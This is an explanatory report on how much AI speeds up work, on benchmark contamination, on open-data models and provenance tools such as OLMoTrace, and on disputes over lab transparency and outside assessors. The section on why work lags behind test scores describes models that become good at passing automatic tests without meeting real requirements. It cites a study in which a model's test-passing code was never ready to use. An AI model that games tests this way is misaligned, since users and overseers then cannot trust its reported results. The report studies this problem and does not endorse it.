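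### How much work AI does inside the labs

The labs should be the first places to show a large effect, since their staff know the tools best and have the newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But this measures the volume of code, and an agent can write a long program where a person would have written a short one. Nobody has shown that the value of the code has risen as much as its volume.

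Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, was much more sober and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. AI completed most of the code changes, but only 11.9% went through with almost no human help, defined as fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1%, engineers set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote parts of it. That definition is strict, since a change that needed three short corrections would count among the 88.1% even if it saved an engineer a week of work.

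A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, explains how AI can write nearly all the code without making the whole process much faster. If coding takes a share *p* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose coding is 40% of the work and AI speeds it up eightfold. The whole then goes about 1.5 times as fast, and even instant coding would only bring that to about 1.7. The remaining time goes on waiting for training runs, getting hold of chips and deciding what to try next.

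Google's public message soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts can both be true. AI may now be doing much of the work needed to keep progress on its old trend, which would make it important even if progress has not sped up. But a company has different reasons for what it emphasizes in a safety report and in an interview about new products. The safety report deserves more weight because it gives a definition and a count.

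OpenAI's figures are also mixed. Its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and pass 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that the company describes people as still central to AI development. Some researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, which suggests that the company finds the agents useful. Outside the labs, early results from a new Epoch AI test suggest that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development, according to Owen in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

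### AI in the wider economy

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

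In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. This spending would raise GDP even if the models were useless. He calls the signs of higher productivity from using AI "debatable and not large".

Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat weak economic results as evidence against claims of AGI. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who projected that AI would raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.66% over ten years. He calculated this projection by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that he expected AI to take over profitably, 4.6%, by an average saving of about 14%. The savings came from trials of tools from around 2022 and 2023. If AI took over 20% of tasks at the same saving, the gain would be about 2.9%, so the projection depends on his assumption about what the models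 can do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 2025 report in which only a minority of firms had seen worthwhile returns.

The figures count against Brockman's claim if he meant AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. Software that outperformed people at most valuable work would probably have had a larger effect on firms' profits, unless few people had had time to use it. Astra had been out for only three months by December 2026, and the surveys mostly cover experience with older models.

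### Why work lags behind test scores

Contamination is one possible reason why models score so well on tests but change so little at work. If the scores came mostly from remembered answers, models would do worse on new tasks. METR's first trial does not fit this explanation well, however. The developers worked on public open-source projects, whose code the models had very probably trained on. That should have helped, but the developers still slowed down.

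Stored answers may add a few points to a benchmark score, but subtracting those points would leave most of the gap between a score of 80% or 90% and a time saving of a fifth or less. Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview suggested that remembered solutions explained only a few points of the model's lead on the SWE-bench tests. The best models also do very well on new mathematics and physics problems that no training set contained.

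The near-copy version of the objection is stronger here. A benchmark task comes with a description, a fixed body of code and a set of automatic tests, and developers can train a model on thousands of tasks in that form. The model can become very good at passing tests without learning to meet the other requirements of real work, which nobody wrote tests for. In August 2025, METR's researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. It passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions they examined was ready to use, because of gaps in documentation, formatting or test coverage.

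A perfectly general system would show the same symptom if it lacked context. The developers in the first trial had worked on their projects for about five years on average, and they knew unwritten rules about what the other maintainers would accept. A brilliant new colleague would not know those rules on the first day either, but people learn them within a few months. A model usually starts each session with only the context someone has given it.

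Unreliability matters because somebody has to check the work. Let *t* be the time a person would need to do a task alone, *r* the time to instruct the model and check its work, and *p* the chance that the result is usable. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the model fails, the expected time is *r* + (1 − *p*)*t*, so using the model saves time only if

*r* < *pt*.

In METR's first trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. At that rate, AI saves time on a one-hour task only if instructing it, waiting and checking take less than about 26 minutes. With the 46% success rate that OpenAI reports for longer research tasks, the limit for a three-hour task is about 83 minutes, which is much easier to stay within. A 90% success rate would raise that limit to 162 minutes. The same model could therefore help a lot on long tasks even if it is a nuisance on short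 ones. Skipping the check is risky because even the best models are inconsistent on elementary questions.

Slow adoption is enough to hide large gains from the economic statistics. If the 16% of employees who use AI every day each got 10% more done, and nobody else gained, total output would rise by about 1.6%. Spread over three years, that is about half a percent a year, which economists would struggle to separate from other influences on growth. Firms also have to reorganise their work before they benefit, and many have barely started.

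AI already writes most of the code at the labs, so adoption is no longer the obstacle there. Checking the code, unstated requirements and work other than coding still slow them down. Elsewhere, most employees do not use AI daily, and much of the delay in adoption would remain even if no benchmark score were affected by contamination.

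## Open models as a check on lab claims

Many questions about contamination are still unsettled because the labs keep their training data private. Some developers do publish theirs, so researchers can test the contamination objection directly on those developers' models. None of these models is close to the frontier, so researchers also have to work out which findings apply to models like GPT-6 Astra.

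### Levels of openness

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and outsiders can only send it requests. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data secret. Open-data models also come with their training data, and usually with the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

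| What an outsider wants to do | Closed model | Open weights | Open weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a score | Only while the company offers the same version | Yes, on a fixed copy | Yes, and at earlier checkpoints |
| Search for test questions | No, only probe the model's answers | No, but probes can also use its token probabilities | Yes, by wording or by meaning |
| Trace an output to documents | No | No | Yes |
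| Retrain without suspect items | No | No, only train the finished model further | Yes, given enough computing power |

Token probabilities can be very useful for detecting memorisation. Lan and colleagues used them to find strong signs of memorised answers in Qwen3, but could not get the probabilities for GPT-5.1. But a model's parameters contain no readable list of its training data. Researchers showed that a Qwen2.5 model could complete questions from an old benchmark, but they could not look up how many copies of those questions its training data contained.

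Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, propose a strict definition of a fully open model. They represent training as a network of datasets and sets of parameters, linked by the computations that turn some into others. A model qualifies only if everything upstream of it is public. A carefully documented model still fails if its makers started from downloaded weights whose original training data is secret.

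Lin and colleagues stop tracing at widely used text collections, even though nobody could repeat the web crawling behind them. This hardly affects a search for test questions, because the text itself is available. Text written by other models is a bigger problem, because a model that had memorised a test could pass on the answers in new wording. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data includes solutions from other companies' models.

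### How OLMoTrace matches an answer to training text

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, offers a tool that compares a model's answer with everything the model trained on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch must not run past the end of a sentence or line, break a word, or sit inside a longer match.
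2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, that is 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

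Reading all the training data for each answer would make the first step far too slow, so Ai2 prepares an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool looks up a phrase by finding where the phrase would belong in this list, as you would find a word in a dictionary. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so 4.6 trillion entries need only about 42 comparisons. In a test on 98 conversations, the slowest part of the process took 4.5 seconds on average.

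For the second step, the tool estimates how likely a stretch would be if its tokens were unrelated:

*P* = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ),

where *p*(*x*) is the share of the training data made up of token *x*. Four common tokens with a share of 1 in 100 each give a *P* of 10⁻⁸, while three rare ones with a share of 1 in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁵. The tool therefore prefers the shorter but rarer stretch.

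A match proves that the words were in the training data but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, not that they caused the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, and the tool found one line of its working in the fine-tuning data, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The answer to the problem is 116, so the match is only to an intermediate step, one that appears in many textbooks.

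*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it describes the tool as identifying memorised content. Its example is a short biography of Celine Dion, in which the matches include her date of birth. A model that knows the date will probably write it in the usual way, which will match thousands of web pages.

The absence of a match proves even less, since the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables and functions. Each search scored 1 if the true source came first in the results, ½ if it came second, and so on. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's average score was 30 to 45 percentage points below the comparison method's. It did better on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name.

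### Models that publish their data

Ai2's Olmo family is the best known. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released the training data, code, logs and decontamination tool for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL make Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which can also process images and sound. Marin is a project of the nonprofit Open Athena. The chipmaker AMD's model, described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), has 16 billion parameters.

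| Model | Parameters | Date | Its developers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | November 2025 | Close to the best open-weight models of its size, such as Qwen 3 32B |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | September 2026 | Matches or beats models that use a similar number of parameters per token |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion and 70 billion | October 2026 | The smaller model leads open-data models of its class on knowledge |
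| Marin Snowball | 67 billion | October 2026 | 9 to 15 months behind open-weight models of similar size |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | November 2026 | The largest roughly equals a 3-billion-parameter open-data model |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that open-data models are still less capable than open-weight ones. Open-data models are even further behind the frontier. In First Proof's October round, a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none of the ten problems, while Astra solved seven on its own.

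Marin is trying to close the gap using a much larger model, which has 535 billion parameters and finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026 (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The team documented the run publicly while it was under way (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*) and, before training ended, published a prediction of the finished model's score on a standard benchmark (Open Athena, 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*). A developer that names its benchmark in advance cannot quietly choose whichever one turns out best. But the run relied on computing power donated by the family foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and few open projects can expect a gift on that scale. Ai2 is also preparing for larger models, with training software designed for the trillion-parameter range, according to *Introducing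 Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026).

Open data is scarcest for the final stages of training, where contamination is most likely to persist. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other new labs buy private collections. A model trained on public data may therefore be a poor guide to the final stages of a frontier lab's training.

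Outsiders can use open data to question a specific gain, such as one reported for Olmo 3.1. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning on 224 processors raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on ZebraLogic by more than four points. Spiesberger and colleagues had found copies of about half of that benchmark's puzzles in the smaller model's data. Ai2 also publishes the larger model's data, so anyone can look for the puzzles there. However, repeating the extra training without them would take about 4,700 processor-days, and not everyone has the computers to do that.

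Olmicro reduces the compute needed for such experiments. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest of its five models takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, while the largest takes a week on 16 such machines. Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints, so a researcher can start partway through training. Repeating the second stage, which uses 100 billion selected tokens, would take about two days on one machine for the largest model, at the same speed per machine. Comparing two such runs, one with test questions in the data and one without, would measure the effect of late contamination on a model that had already trained on far more text per parameter than the models in most earlier experiments.

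### Objections to relying on open models

The most serious objection is that findings from weak models may not apply to strong ones. A frontier model can memorise a text from fewer copies, but it can also answer more questions without having memorised the answers. Apertus's developers also trained its first version in a way that suppresses word-for-word memorisation, so tests on it might understate how much contamination matters in other models.

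Open-data models can still help researchers to calibrate the probes they use on closed ones. Suppose a probe flags a share *d* of the questions known to be in an open-data model's training data, and a share *f* of questions known to be absent. If it flags a share *q* of a benchmark when applied to a closed model, the estimated share that leaked is

*c* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Reddy M and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of MMLU questions with fill-in tests, but they did not know *f*, the share of clean questions the tests would flag. If the tests flag 90% of leaked questions and 60% of clean ones, the estimated share of leaked questions is 42%. A stronger model is better at guessing missing words in questions it has never seen, so an *f* measured on a weak model would be too low, and the corrected estimate of contamination would still be too high.

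Developers may also worry that openness invites criticism that secretive rivals escape. Researchers reported duplicates of test questions in Olmo 3's training data, but nobody could search Astra's because it is secret. In fairness, critics and leaderboards should treat a model with secret data as unchecked, not as clean. Open-data developers would then get credit for making a search possible, even when it finds something embarrassing.

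Copyright and privacy are harder to deal with. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material in the training data easier to find. The Apertus team removed personal information, left out material with restrictive licences and respected website owners' opt-outs from crawling, even for pages collected before the owners opted out. This makes the data easier to publish, but the model then trains on a different selection of text from its commercial rivals. No lab could publish its users' private conversations, which are the evidence at issue in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

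Some people object to open models because criminals can misuse a downloaded model, remove its safeguards by training it further, and keep using it after its developer discovers a danger. The Apertus team requires users to accept a usage policy before downloading, which provides a record but will not stop anyone who lies. The objection applies mainly to releasing the weights, while the evidence about contamination is mainly in the data, so a lab could let outsiders search its training data without releasing the model. Full retraining would still have to happen inside the lab.

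### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a lab advertises its scores honestly. In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That rating put Maverick in second place. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version people could download ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

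Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the site before the release. Choosing the highest-rated of many versions can inflate the rating by chance alone. If 27 equally good versions had ratings with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

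Open weights helped people discover the problem, because they could run the downloadable model and see that it behaved differently. They could not investigate a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, because the company had kept the training data secret. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied the rumour. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

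Publishing the data would not have prevented this kind of exaggeration either, since the score belonged to another version of the model. A leaderboard can prevent it by testing the exact file that the public can download. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Outsiders can repeat Meta's tests on the released weights.

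### The mathematicians' challenge to OpenAI

Closed models have caused particular friction in mathematics, where researchers expect to examine each other's methods. Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system it announced in 2024, according to Scientific American. In June 2026 mathematicians warned in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that AI threatened the independent verification of proofs, and that models often fail to cite the work they draw on.

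The conflict sharpened after the Navier–Stokes proof. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medalists published an open letter criticizing AI companies' approach to mathematics (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Ten days later, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) announced that the same unreleased model had solved more than 100 other open problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up AGMAI as an independent, unpaid group instead. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

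AGMAI consulted other mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. It said labs that continued testing should publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, along with how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

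OpenAI followed part of this advice when it released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. It disclosed how many problems were attempted and estimated the computing used, but summarized the model's reasoning for only ten results, fewer than 3% of the 372 problems. It refused to stop using the internal model, arguing that such tests help it develop tools for scientists and that it was working to release the model responsibly. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians doubted they could build on the results without access to the model. In a statement the day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM (2026)).

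Later in October, AGMAI objected again, this time because OpenAI had chosen certain scientists to lead in understanding a result it was still withholding from others. The group wanted everyone to have the same access and saw "no scientific reason" for further delay once the Lean version was complete (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026).

The mathematicians were mainly defending human understanding and fair access, not investigating contamination. Outsiders can check a proof in Lean without the model, but they need access to test claims about the model itself, such as how often it succeeds and whether it depends on hints in the prompt. Even releasing the model would not resolve the Navier–Stokes dispute, because outsiders could ask it for the proof again but could not tell whether it had trained on Tristan Buckmaster's drafts.

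### Private tests, assessors and disclosure laws

Private test questions are a practical check on closed models as long as the lab has no access to them. FrontierMath did not meet this condition, because OpenAI had access to its questions. Testers also have to send their questions to the company to test a closed model, so they need a guarantee that it will not keep the questions for training. A private test set cannot show whether a model drew on an unpublished proof.

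In autumn 2026 two labs began giving outside assessors much deeper access. Anthropic gave six METR researchers access like that of employees and cannot veto what they publish, according to Linford's *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (2026). The company can still require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

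An assessor inside a lab could settle whether a particular text was in the training data, but only if the agreed scope covered every stage of training, including data taken from users, and the assessor was free to report an embarrassing result. Such assessments are mainly about safety, so a mathematician with a complaint cannot assume that an assessor will investigate it.

Disclosure laws require much less detail. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of new general-purpose models. In the official template, developers name large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they trained on users' conversations. California has required a summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems since January 2026, including when the developer collected the data and first used it. A summary that listed GitHub,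 which hosts both ordinary programs and copies of benchmarks, would not show whether the model had trained on a particular test. Both laws apply to models that a company makes available to others, so they did not cover OpenAI's internal model when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Researchers also publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a voluntary scorecard that rates companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. It began in October 2023 with ten companies, and 14 submitted reports for the second edition in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The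 index can show which companies refuse to answer questions about their data, but it does not examine the data.

A contamination dispute usually involves two questions: whether the model trained on the disputed material, and whether that changed the result.

| Check | Was the material in the data? | Did it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Published data, code and checkpoints | Yes, apart from some rewordings | Yes, by retraining |
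| Open weights alone | Sometimes, from what the model can recite | Partly, by comparing old and new questions |
| Private test set | No direct evidence | Partly, for a benchmark score |
| Assessor with access to all the data | Yes, apart from some rewordings | Only if the lab also runs an experiment |
| EU or California summary | Rarely | No |
| Transparency index | No | No |

Answering the first question reliably for a disputed text would require either published data or an assessor with full access. The second requires an experiment, and no lab is likely to repeat the pretraining of a frontier model to satisfy a critic. A lab could repeat a late stage of training much more cheaply, starting from a checkpoint and leaving out the disputed material. In the Navier–Stokes case, if an assessor found Buckmaster's drafts only in the data for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, OpenAI could rerun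 those stages without the drafts and give the original and retrained models the same prompts.
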